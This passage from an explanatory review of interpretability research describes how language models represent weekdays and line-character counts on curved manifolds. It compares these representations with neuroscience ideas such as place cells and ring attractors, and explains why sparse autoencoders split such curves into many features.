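Steering also worked best along the curve. Moving in a straight line from the activations for 300 towards those for 700 could bring the mean of the output to 500, but it made the spread far too wide, while following the curve kept the spread close to 100. The model itself took a different route when a list switched from numbers around 300 to numbers around 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model passed through less certain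 states, somewhat as the weekday activations moved in towards the centre. So even where every point on a curve has a meaning, the model may not move along the curve from one value to another.

Sarfati and colleagues caution that they studied only numerical settings. Their work and the temperature results together make it likely that some fitted curves are continuous in the full sense. The most useful next step would be to apply the sensitivity and natural-text tests to a concept that may have such a curve, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues suggest.

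### Ring, cycle or seven states

"Seven states in cyclic order" best fits the evidence on how Llama 3.1 8B represents a word that names a day. "Cycle" is also accurate if it means only that the days are in order and Sunday leads back to Monday. "Ring" suggests that the positions between the days also mean something, but tests in this model did not support either of the two most plausible meanings, time of day and uncertainty.

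The case for seven separate states is weaker in other models. In Mistral 7B, the sensitivity results support separate states more strongly than in Llama, but "weekend" suggests that there may be more than seven. GPT-2 XL shows little sign of separate states at all. If models turn out to occupy intermediate positions without steering, "ring" may also suit the late activations just before an answer, where those positions produce a mixture of neighbouring days. Two researchers from the original weekday paper and one from the steering paper commented on a draft by Gupta and colleagues, but neither group appears to have published a reply.

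A reader who sees the days described as a "ring" would expect a small push from Wednesday towards Thursday to have a small effect, and a push twice as large to have about twice the effect. If the description were "seven states in cyclic order", they would expect almost no change at first and then a rapid switch to Thursday, which is what happens when researchers steer Llama at layer 2.

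## Character counts on a curved line

The length of a line in characters, like the day of the week, takes only discrete values. But a line can have 150 or more different lengths, and mistaking 42 for 43 is a much smaller error than mistaking one day for another. Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count and uses it to determine where a line should end.

### A line that is nearly full

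Source code, old emails and court rulings often have line breaks at a fixed width, and language models learn to predict them. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a model has to work out how many characters the line already has, how many it can hold, and how long the next word is.

In the researchers' main example, the line limit is 50 characters, although the text never gives that number. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. In a second version, the atomic number is 50. Adding a space and "tin" brings the line to only 46 characters, so the word fits.

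The model also has to infer the limit. An earlier line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. At 51 or 52, "aluminum" would just fit. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines evidence from several lines. But when they rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line at every width.

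### Four accounts of one count

Gurnee and colleagues describe Haiku's representation of the count in four ways, each of which suits a different job.

| Account | What gives the count | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten features | Which features are active, and how strongly | Finding the representation |
| A six-dimensional subspace | The activation's position in the subspace | Changing the count to see the effect |
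| A one-dimensional curve | The nearest point on the curve | Following how the model builds and uses the count |
| 150 probes, one per count | A probability for each count | Analysing the weights of single attention heads |

The ten features are among 10 million learned by a relative of the SAE. Each is active on one stretch of the line, much as a place cell in an animal's brain is active in one location. One responds to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another to roughly 45 to 65, and the stretches get wider as the count grows. Two or three features are usually active at once. Blending their directions closely reproduces the average activation for each of the 150 counts, though the reproduced curve has slight kinks near the features' directions.

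The point on the curve nearest to the activation gives the estimated count, and the size of the activation within the subspace indicates the confidence of the estimate, as the radius does for the weekday circle.

After the second layer, the probes' estimates of the count are typically off by 5 characters, while the decision about "aluminum" depends on a single character. Later layers make the representation more precise, but at this stage it would be too precise to say that the model has an exact count of 42.

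### Why the curve ripples

Neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart if a model represented 150 counts in the simplest way, by spacing them evenly along one direction. The point for 150 would be 150 times as far from the origin as the point for 1, so keeping neighbours far enough apart would require large activations. Large activations wouldn't solve the problem, because the model rescales activations before using them. This rescaling mainly preserves their angles, and the angles between neighbouring points become tiny far along a line.

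The opposite extreme is to give each count its own perpendicular direction. This would separate the counts perfectly, but it would use 150 dimensions for one quantity. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 130, so a small error would be as bad as a large one.

A better arrangement makes each count similar to its neighbours and unrelated to distant counts. Gurnee and colleagues use a toy version to show what happens when such an arrangement has to fit into a few dimensions. They put the points around a circle to avoid the complication of a first and last count. The desired similarity between two points, plotted against the distance between them, forms a narrow peak. Such a peak is a sum of many waves, and each wave needs two dimensions.

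Five dimensions have room for a constant and the two slowest waves. If the desired peak is extremely narrow, the similarity between two points at an angle θ apart becomes:

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The similarity between two points is 1 when they coincide, falls to 0 at 72°, reaches about −0.25 near 105°, and climbs back to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound ringing, after the similar effect in signal processing. For the points to have these similarities, the curve must bend away from itself and partly back again, which produces the ripples. In Haiku, the probe for one count likewise responds weakly to some counts far from its own.

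A simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions produced the same pattern when each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the loops that Modell and colleagues plotted for colours and dates.

Both models show that a rippled curve is an efficient way to pack many values into few dimensions, but they don't show that Haiku learned one for this reason. Karkada and colleagues explain the rippled curve of years by how often words occur together. That explanation doesn't apply directly to the character count, which is not a word in the text and which Haiku has to calculate. But the mathematics is closely related, because in both accounts the ripples are the slowest waves of a pattern in which similarity depends on distance.

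The wave construction also allows a single linear operation to slide the whole curve along itself, so that every count lands on the point for a slightly larger count. The simulated curves generally lack this property, but Haiku's curve has it, and the model uses it to detect the end of the line.

### From word lengths to a line break

Haiku's embeddings place token lengths from 1 to 14 characters on a small rippled curve. Attention heads then add up these lengths to get the character count. The heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

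A head spreads a fixed amount of attention over earlier tokens. The counting heads use the previous line break as a default target. For about four tokens, one head in the first layer attends only to the line break and pushes the estimated character count towards 5 to 20. As the line continues, the head shifts its attention to the recent words. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. The "aluminum" line has six words, a number and a comma before the break, so the default estimate of 40 would be close to the true count of 42.

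Other heads switch at different distances from the line break. Each head in the first layer contributes points along nearly a straight line, but the sum across heads is curved. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

The model represents the width of a finished line on a second curve, at the token for the line break. It compares the current count with this width using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. An attention head calculates a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token, and attends most to tokens whose keys point in the same direction as the query. A boundary head's weights rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity between the directions for counts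 and widths is at most about 0.25 before this rotation, and close to 1 for the best-matched pairs after it. A head that shifted the count by 8 would match a count of 42 with a width of 50 and attend strongly to the line break.

This would not work if each quantity lay along a single direction, because comparing them would amount to multiplying them. With a width of 50, a count of 42 would score 2,100 and a count of 49 would score 2,450. The score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking at a chosen distance from the edge.

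A single boundary head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so Haiku combines several heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer. Each head distinguishes some distances well, and together they produce a two-dimensional curve on which the distances from the edge are evenly spaced.

About nine-tenths of the way through the model, it represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The activation at each position in the text contains the sum of one point from each subspace. A flat boundary can separate the sums where the next word fits on the line from those where it is too long. In the worked line, 50 − 42 leaves 8 characters, so a space and "tin" fit because they need 4, but a space and "aluminum" do not because they need 9.

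Gurnee and colleagues tested this boundary, which uses only three dimensions, on real text. Given a random place with a line break and a random place without one, the boundary ranks the place with the break higher 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because the model expected a different word. The researchers think the final step must involve more than this, for example to handle words made of several tokens.

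### Changing the count, and fooling it

To check that the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the count subspace at one early layer. This made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. Removing a random subspace of the same size did little harm. This kind of test can mislead if the subspace also holds unrelated features, but the researchers argue that this is less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features.

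They also replaced one count with another. To make the model treat the 42-character line as having *c* characters, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for *c*:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for *c*

They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers, setting the count for the second-to-last token 6 lower to keep the two counts consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the removal, because it tests a specific value rather than the subspace as a whole.

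The researchers then looked for text that would mislead the counting heads. In ordinary data, some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in git diffs (lists of changes between versions of a file). A line count in a diff may need to start after that marker. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to both it and the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line correctly.

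The researchers call such cases "visual illusions", by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols and delimiters, and strings that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to lower it more. The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

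Nobody could predict these errors from the curve alone, because it shows where the model puts a count of 42 but not which tokens the model treats as the start of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found the "@@" case by studying what else the heads do.

### Two descriptions and a complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the features and the curve are two valid descriptions of the same thing. In the feature description, the count depends on which features are active, and a boundary head is a table of how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. In the curve description, the count is a position on a curve, which the head rotates.

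The geometric description gives a reader less to keep track of than the feature description. If ten features covered the count and another ten covered the width, the feature description would include 100 interactions for each boundary head. The geometric description needs only the two curves and an offset. The researchers call the extra burden of the feature description a "complexity tax". They still regard a correct feature description as a real achievement, particularly since a program can find the features automatically.

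Feature sets of different sizes covered the count in much the same way, which supports the idea that the ten stretches are more than an accident of training. But the two descriptions are not perfectly interchangeable. The researchers found three features that cover roughly the same 20 to 45 characters and respond differently to the line's width. One is active at every width, one responds more strongly on long lines, and one responds more strongly when the count is close to the edge. A curve made by averaging over widths omits these differences, and the features reproduce the activations only approximately.

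The geometric description is also limited in practice because it requires knowing in advance which quantity to plot. To plot this curve, the researchers had to label every token with its character count. They warn that this approach works for familiar continuous quantities but becomes difficult for concepts that nobody knows how to quantify.

The researchers began with probes and patching but made little progress, because they had not separated the current character count from the line width and did not expect the width to appear only at line breaks. Examining features helped them identify the right quantities, but the feature labels did not help. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading examples did not show how they differed, so the researchers had to test them on text with controlled line widths to find out.

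One family of features represents how many characters were left when a line ended early. If 8 characters were left, the next word was probably too long to fit, which helps the model predict that word. Someone skimming the examples might label all of these features "newline".

### The same curve in other models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the curve in open models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looks for it in several model families. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B. Three principal components account for 96.8% of the variation among the model's average activations. Removing those three dimensions raised the model's typical error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters.

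The curve looks like a helix. To test that description, Todd and colleagues fitted an ideal three-dimensional helix that makes one turn every 155 characters. It explained 69% of the variation among individual activations for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when they extended the range to 300, because the real curve did not make a second turn in those three dimensions. Removing the three directions that define the ideal helix had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, while removing the top three principal components had a large one, so the formula fits the shape without identifying the directions that matter most.

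They also trained a small add-on to push the activations towards the ideal helix, without showing it any correct line breaks. Across widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But training the activations so that a linear probe gave the right count reduced it almost as much, to 7.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from a more accurate count rather than the helical shape.

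In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) show that the comparison between two curves also occurs outside line breaking. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words, and found three heads in one layer whose combined output grows as the sentence approaches that length. When a prompt contains several random strings of equal length, the same heads compare the position in the current string with the length of the earlier ones. The two curves align where the position equals the length, and they show the same ringing as in Haiku.

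To find other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where these heads' typical output near the end of a sentence was strong. They found the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells and lines of haiku. They chose the examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so it is unclear how much the model relies on the heads in each case. Still, the label "nearing an expected length" would fit the evidence better than "characters left in the line", which is too narrow.

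### Brackets, tables and indentation

Models also need to track other ordered quantities. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of table cells, and the order of magnitude of numbers. The table shows how well probes read each quantity on new examples, and how many principal components account for 90% of the variation among its average activations.

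| Quantity | Best probe score in each model | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 94–95% correct | 2–3, but 1 in Qwen's middle layers |
| Table row | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Size of a number | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table columns lie on one-dimensional manifolds, as Haiku's character count does, and that the size of a number has no coherent manifold. The first conclusion is doubtful, because counting components measures the dimension of the space a curve occupies rather than of the curve itself. By that measure, Haiku's curve has about six dimensions. A quantity that needs only one component lies close to a straight line, so it can't ripple much. Even a line may be the wrong description of bracket depth, because in Gemma 2 2B the average activations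 for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical, while depth 0 stands apart. The main distinction may be whether a token is inside brackets.

They attribute the difference between tasks to whether the model can get the quantity from the current token alone, which they say it can do for bracket depth and table columns. But the same bracket can appear at depth 2 or depth 7, and the same separator in any column, so the model has to use earlier tokens for both. Their bracket probe was also right on at least 99% of its training examples, which suggests that it had partly memorised them.

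The result for numbers doesn't conflict with the helix. Bassi and Tomar averaged all numbers with the same power of ten, such as 123 and 987, which would blur any circle for the last digit.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head distorts the distances between average activations, with 0 meaning that relative distances stay the same. The largest distortion for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen3 4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. The strongest heads for indentation in Qwen kept the levels roughly in order, while those for number size did not. Bassi and Tomar call this distortion twisting, the term that Gurnee and colleagues used for boundary heads. But a pure rotation would score 0 because it leaves every distance unchanged. Gemma could therefore have boundary heads despite its low scores, and Qwen's high score is not evidence that it has them. Testing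 for boundary heads would require comparing two curves, such as those for the indentation of the current line and the previous line.

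## Place cells, tuning curves and ring attractors as descriptions

Neuroscientists have studied curved and circular codes in brains for decades, and researchers who study language models have borrowed many of their terms, including "place cell". A borrowed term brings a concept and often a test for it, but it can also imply a mechanism or purpose that nobody has shown in the model. Calling something a ring attractor, for example, makes a claim about how a circuit behaves over time, which implies much more than a tuning curve does, since a tuning curve is only a graph.

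### Tuning curves

A tuning curve shows how strongly a unit responds at each value of a quantity. For a neuron, the response is usually its firing rate. For a feature in a language model, researchers vary one quantity in the text and record how active the feature is. Bhalla and colleagues plot such curves for SAE features. Applying the term to language models requires few assumptions, because it describes a measurement and implies nothing about how the response arises or what the network does with it.

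A tuning curve need not have a peak. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* describes 57 neurons in monkeys shown varying numbers of items. The firing rate rose steadily with the number in 14 neurons and fell steadily in 17. In 28 of these 31, the rate varied significantly with both the number and its logarithm, so even a clear tuning curve may not show whether a neuron's scale is linear or logarithmic.

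The graph also shows only how a feature responds to the quantity on its axis. The three Haiku features that respond differently to line width would look much more alike than they are if they were plotted against the character count alone.

### Place cells, boundary cells and the number sense

John O'Keefe and John Dostrovsky discovered place cells in the rat hippocampus in 1971. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* explains that a place cell fires most when the animal's head is within one area, whichever way the animal faces, and very little elsewhere, and that this area differs from cell to cell.

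Gurnee and colleagues compare Haiku's features with place cells on a one-dimensional track. The features respond as place cells do, but the word "place" suggests a location rather than a count. A rat can reach the same spot by several routes, so experimenters can separate where it is from how far it has run. In a line of text, the position and the number of characters since the line break are the same.

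Place cells also remap, meaning the areas they cover change relative to one another when the animal enters a different environment. If Haiku's features did the same, a feature that covers 35 to 55 characters in prose might cover a different range in source code. If the features only tracked character count, their ranges would stay the same. Comparing tuning curves across kinds of text would test how far the analogy holds.

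The features' widening ranges suggest a comparison with the number sense of animals instead. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* reviews recordings from humans, monkeys and crows. In all three, some neurons respond most to a preferred number of dots, and neurons that prefer larger numbers respond to a wider range. This fits the Weber–Fechner law, under which how easily two quantities can be told apart depends on their ratio. In its simplest form, the law predicts that a neuron that prefers 80 dots responds to a range twice as wide as one that prefers 40.

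Haiku's ranges could also widen because small errors accumulate as the model adds up token lengths along the line. If these errors were independent, the typical total error would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, so the range at 80 characters would be only about 1.4 times as wide as at 40. Widening alone is therefore weak evidence that Haiku shares a number code with animals, and the rate of widening would be better evidence.

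Boundary cells fire when an animal is at a certain distance and direction from a wall, which allows a more specific test. *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum* (Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues, 2014) reports that adding a new barrier inside the enclosure gave most cells that fired near the outer walls a second firing area in the predicted place. These cells also typically responded to a sudden drop much as they did to a wall.

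Haiku has features that respond at particular distances from the end of a line. The mechanism behind them also works for other separators, such as double line breaks and vertical bars, much as the rat's cells respond to both walls and drops. But Haiku has to infer where a line will end from earlier lines, whereas a rat can sense a wall, so "distance from an expected edge" describes these features better than "boundary" alone.

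Even in rats, neuroscientists disagree about what boundary responses are for. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* proposes that these responses come from predictable patterns of movement, such as running alongside walls, rather than from a code for distance and direction. So calling a feature a boundary cell does not establish what it does.

### From single cells to populations

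In a population code, the value depends on the activity of many cells together. Kim, Rouault and colleagues used such a code to read a fruit fly's heading in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017). They divided a ring-shaped set of neurons into 16 segments and added up one arrow for each:

**v** = Σ *a*ᵢ (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the activity in segment *i*, and θᵢ is the segment's angle around the ring. The direction of **v** gives the heading, and its length gives the strength of the signal. If the segments at 0° and 22.5° are equally active and the rest are inactive, **v** points to 11.25°, so the population can indicate directions between those of its segments.

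Haiku's count features fit this description because two or three are usually active at once and their relative strengths narrow down the count. But they are a population in a weaker sense than the 28 neurons that add numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Those neurons are parts of the model itself, while a separate network learned the count features.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether to explain the brain through single cells or populations. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recall the old idea of a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, describe a later shift, in work by Chung and Abbott among others, from single tuned cells towards the geometry of whole populations. Neuroscience therefore has terms for both the features and the curve, but neuroscientists have not agreed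 on a reason to prefer one.

Research on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, has developed similarly. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in its early layers that each detect curves over a narrow range of orientations. Together the neurons cover a full turn, with some gaps. SAE features later filled most of the gaps, but still divided the orientations among many detectors. Fel and colleagues trained a network whose features can each have several dimensions, and found one that stayed active at every orientation.

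They found that this single feature represents orientation by combining several waves. A wave that repeats every 360° accounts for 59% of the variation, one that repeats every 180° for 18%, and one that repeats every 120° for 12%. The 180° wave may explain the earlier puzzle of why some families of curve detectors respond the same way when a curve turns by 180°.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons "read from" a single curve of orientations. The geometry supports describing the neurons together, but it does not show that later layers use the curve as a unit, because the same curve would appear even if those layers used the neurons one at a time.

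### What makes a ring an attractor

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines an attractor as the smallest set of states towards which all nearby states eventually flow. In a ring attractor, those states form a ring. In the standard model, neurons with similar preferred directions support one another's activity and suppress the rest, which leaves one "bump" of activity. The pattern of connections is the same all the way around the ring, so the bump can rest anywhere on it. The circuit corrects disturbances that push its activity off the ring, but not those that move it along the ring. The bump's position can therefore act as a memory, although noise makes it drift.

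Kim and colleagues tested this in flies that flew in place, with their heads fixed, in front of a display. A single bump followed the fly's heading relative to the scene and persisted in darkness. They then used light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring, and the old bump faded as a new one formed. When they switched off the light, the artificial bump settled at a normal strength and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

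The slow drift is important evidence against the idea that the segments simply compete until one wins, because the bump should then sometimes vanish and reappear far away. Vivek Jayaraman, one of the researchers, called the circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor" in the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017). Khona and Fiete caution that researchers had not yet mapped the full range of states in the fly's circuit, which may do more than track heading.

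Khona and Fiete also warn that finding a ring of activity is not enough to establish an attractor. If the input already varies around a ring, or if one-way connections project it onto one, the activity will form a ring even if it has no tendency to settle there. This could easily be true of the weekday circle, since even fixed word vectors can place months in a circle. The next table compares the weekday circle with head-direction cells in rodents on Khona and Fiete's four main predictions. The last prediction applies only to circuits that track a changing quantity, as the fly's compass does.

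| Prediction | Head-direction cells in rodents | Weekday circle in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Activity stays near a ring | Yes | Yes, though perhaps only at seven places on it |
| Activity returns after a disturbance | Yes | Some evidence that later layers dampen small changes near each day |
| The same ring persists without input that sets the position | Yes, including during dreaming sleep | Not shown |
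| Equal changes take up equal lengths of the ring | Yes | Roughly, with neighbouring days 44° to 60° apart in Llama 3.1 8B |

### Whether a language model can settle

When a standard language model processes a token, each layer acts once, with its own weights, so the activation can't settle through repeated application of the same rule. Nothing in this process corresponds to a neural circuit holding its activity for several seconds in the dark. Khona and Fiete note that a few one-way steps can also correct errors, but they consider recurrence, in which a circuit's output feeds back into it, indispensable for holding activity over time.

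The low-sensitivity spokes around the weekday circle could be this one-way kind of error correction. They would also fit seven separate attractors better than a ring, because sensitivity is lowest at the days themselves. Like the fly's heading, Haiku's character count changes from moment to moment. But attention recalculates the count from earlier tokens, whereas the fly's circuit updates a position it already holds.

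Fernando and Guitchounts treat the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as steps in time. They moved the last token's activation to various points in the plane of its two largest principal components and followed it through the next few layers. When they did this in the middle layers, the activation tended to return towards its usual path, a tendency they call a "pseudo-attractor". Changes at the first layer or near the last one often left it far away.

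A ring attractor would have to behave differently, undoing moves off the ring but preserving moves along it. A model that always returned to the same path would lose the weekday. The experiment also used only one prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that activations during reasoning oscillate instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors, which further weakens the comparison.

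Looped language models are better candidates because they apply the same layers repeatedly. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of these models for 128 loops on mathematics problems. In three of them, the activations quickly approached a fixed point, where another loop changes almost nothing, but in the fourth, Ouro, the activations kept drifting.

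These fixed points are attractors in some sense, but they are probably not memories like the fly's. The three models that settled receive the original input again on every loop. Blayney and colleagues write part of the update as *x* → *Ax* + *Be*, where *x* is the current state, *e* is the input, and *A* and *B* are matrices. If repeated multiplication by *A* shrinks every state to zero, this part of the update always ends at:

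*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*Be*

where *I* is the matrix that leaves a state unchanged. The formula contains the input but not the starting state, so any artificial change would fade. It omits the nonlinear part of the update, which could create several resting states. But *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports that one looped model reached the same fixed points, orbits or drifts from different starting states.

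Blayney and colleagues use the word "cyclic" because each layer in the loop has its own fixed point, so the activation passes through the same points in the same order on every loop. This cycle follows the order of the layers, not a cyclic concept such as the days of the week. Some tokens trace more complicated orbits, and *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) leaves open whether these help the computation or only delay settling.

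A test closer to the fly experiment would start with a looped model whose activation has settled while processing a question about Monday. Researchers could move the activation to Thursday's position, replace "Monday" in the repeated input with a neutral word, and let the loops continue. If the activation stayed near Thursday, the model would be storing the day. They could then start the activation halfway between two days. A ring attractor would hold that position, while seven separate attractors would pull it to one of the days.

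### Measuring the shape itself

Neuroscientists have also measured the shape of neural activity without first arranging the data by the quantity that the activity represents. Each grid cell fires at many places in an enclosure, and these places form a repeating hexagonal pattern. When an animal moves far enough in either of two directions, a group of grid cells returns to the same combined activity. Attractor models therefore predict that the group's activity lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

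In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested whether the activity of six groups of grid cells in rats forms a torus. They treated each group's activity at each moment as a point and reduced the points to six dimensions. They then used persistent cohomology, which tracks the holes that appear and close as balls around all the points grow together. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity, and all six groups showed this pattern. These features lasted longer than any in 1,000 versions of the data with shuffled spike times.

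The torus also appeared when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the cells' usual firing patterns. It was present in five of the six groups during dreaming sleep and in four during deeper sleep, and individual cells kept roughly the same positions on it. Since sleeping rats receive little information about their location, the torus's persistence during sleep is better evidence for an attractor than its shape alone. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed, so the shape does not simply reflect the animal's movement.

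The mechanism that produces the torus in grid cell activity is not settled. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that rhythmic activity plays a key role in making the torus appear. The measured shape may therefore depend on more than the connections in an attractor network.

The same method could check the weekday circle without fitting a smooth curve to the averages. For seven evenly spaced days on a circle of radius 1, the balls first touch at a radius of 0.43, and the central hole closes at a radius of 1. The hole in a continuous ring also closes at a radius of 1 but appears much earlier. The clearer difference is that the seven days remain separate pieces until the balls reach a radius of 0.43. Neither measurement shows whether the days are in calendar order, so researchers would still need the labels to check that.

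### Borrowing tests and borrowing names

Some of these tests are easier to run on language models than on animals. Researchers with access to a model can record every activation, repeat an input exactly, change one direction at a time and inspect every connection. They can look for remapping, add a boundary or measure a shape without assuming that the model works like a brain.

The names need more care, as neuroscientists found with the word "map". In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats learn "something like a field map" of their surroundings. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* calls the analogy unfortunate because it suggested a flat sheet in the brain, which did not fit the anatomy and seemed implausible to many researchers. Neuroscientists now use "map" more abstractly, to mean a correspondence between neural activity and the world that supports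 inferences such as the shortest route between two places.

Gurnee and colleagues say their analogies are imperfect. "Active from about 35 to 55 characters after a line break" describes the measured response of one of Haiku's features. Calling the feature a "place cell" makes the response easier to picture, but it can also lead readers to expect remapping, navigation and a map, none of which follows from the tuning curve.

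## How sparse autoencoders split a curve into separate features

Sparse autoencoders split curves in other models much as they split Haiku's character count into ten features. They do this mainly because of the sparsity penalty on using many features at once.

### Why sparsity favours local features

Two perpendicular directions can rebuild any point in the weekday plane if their strengths can be negative. An ordinary SAE doesn't allow negative strengths, so suppose it uses four directions, one each way along both axes. On the idealised circle, Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), so the SAE rebuilds it with strengths of 0.90 and 0.43. A common form of the sparsity penalty, called L1, adds up the strengths, which gives 1.33. If the SAE also has a direction that points straight at Thursday, it can rebuild the same point with a single strength of 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours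 the one that uses the Thursday direction, because its penalty is lower.

If *n* directions evenly spaced around the circle rebuild every point exactly, each point from the two nearest directions, the average penalty is tan(π/*n*) / (π/*n*). That is 1.27 for 4 directions, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24, so each extra direction lowers the penalty by less. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports this pattern in SAEs trained on points from a circle. The total loss fell slightly with each added direction and levelled off only after the circle had taken up dozens of them.

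Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved a more general version in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. With an L1 penalty of size λ, the best feature strengths are each too small by λ, because shrinking them that far lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. In two dimensions, the reconstruction therefore falls short by λ along each axis, or 1.41λ along the diagonal. Adding a new direction lowers the total loss if the error along it is larger than λ, so adding a diagonal direction helps even though the axes already span the plane.

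Many newer SAEs limit how many directions can be active at once instead of using an L1 penalty. A tight limit also leads to splitting. If an SAE can use only one direction at a time for a circle, it needs 32 directions to keep every error below 10% of the radius, and 63 to keep it below 5%. Dalili and Mahdavi show that the problem gets worse with more dimensions. For a feature that fills *d* dimensions, with only *k* directions active at once, the number of directions needed grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((*d* − *k*)/*k*), where ε is the allowed error. With four dimensions and one active direction, halving the allowed error raises this bound eightfold. If *d* directions can be active at once, the SAE needs only *d* directions in total.

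### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues define an SAE as capturing a manifold, such as a curve, if one small, fixed group of features can rebuild every point on it to within a chosen error. The group should have no more features than the manifold's ambient dimension. They distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, separate regions share almost no features. In dilution, the sets of active features overlap heavily, but no small group can rebuild the whole manifold.

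| Arrangement | What it could look like for weekdays | Features active on "Thursday" |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Two features that act as axes, with a fixed offset that keeps both strengths positive | Both, as on every other day |
| Shattering | One feature for each day | One |
| Dilution | A dozen features, such as "midweek" and "Thursday or Friday" | Several, some of them also active on neighbouring days |

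Nobody knows the true shapes inside a real model, so Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices, doughnuts, Möbius strips and line segments. Each activation was a 128-dimensional sum of points from four of the shapes. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 directions and allowed between 3 and 25 of them to be active at once. For each shape, they kept only the few directions that best spanned it and measured how much of the shape those directions could rebuild.

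The SAEs went through all three arrangements as the limit rose. Under the tightest limits, unrelated shapes shared features and each shape was broken into fragments. Under moderate limits, small groups of features captured whole shapes. Under the loosest limits, many redundant features were active at every point.

The exact location of the middle range is less clear. Capture, as measured by the reconstruction score, was best with about 4 active features. This is surprising because four of these shapes together occupy 10 or 11 dimensions on average. The pattern of which features were active together was cleanest with between 8 and 16 active features, which fits that number of dimensions better.

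### Years, days and temperatures in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions each, and analysed only those that accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the activations. They repeated the reconstruction test on quantities such as age, temperature and colour. The score kept rising as they added features and levelled off only when the number of features was well above each shape's ambient dimension, which fits their definition of dilution.

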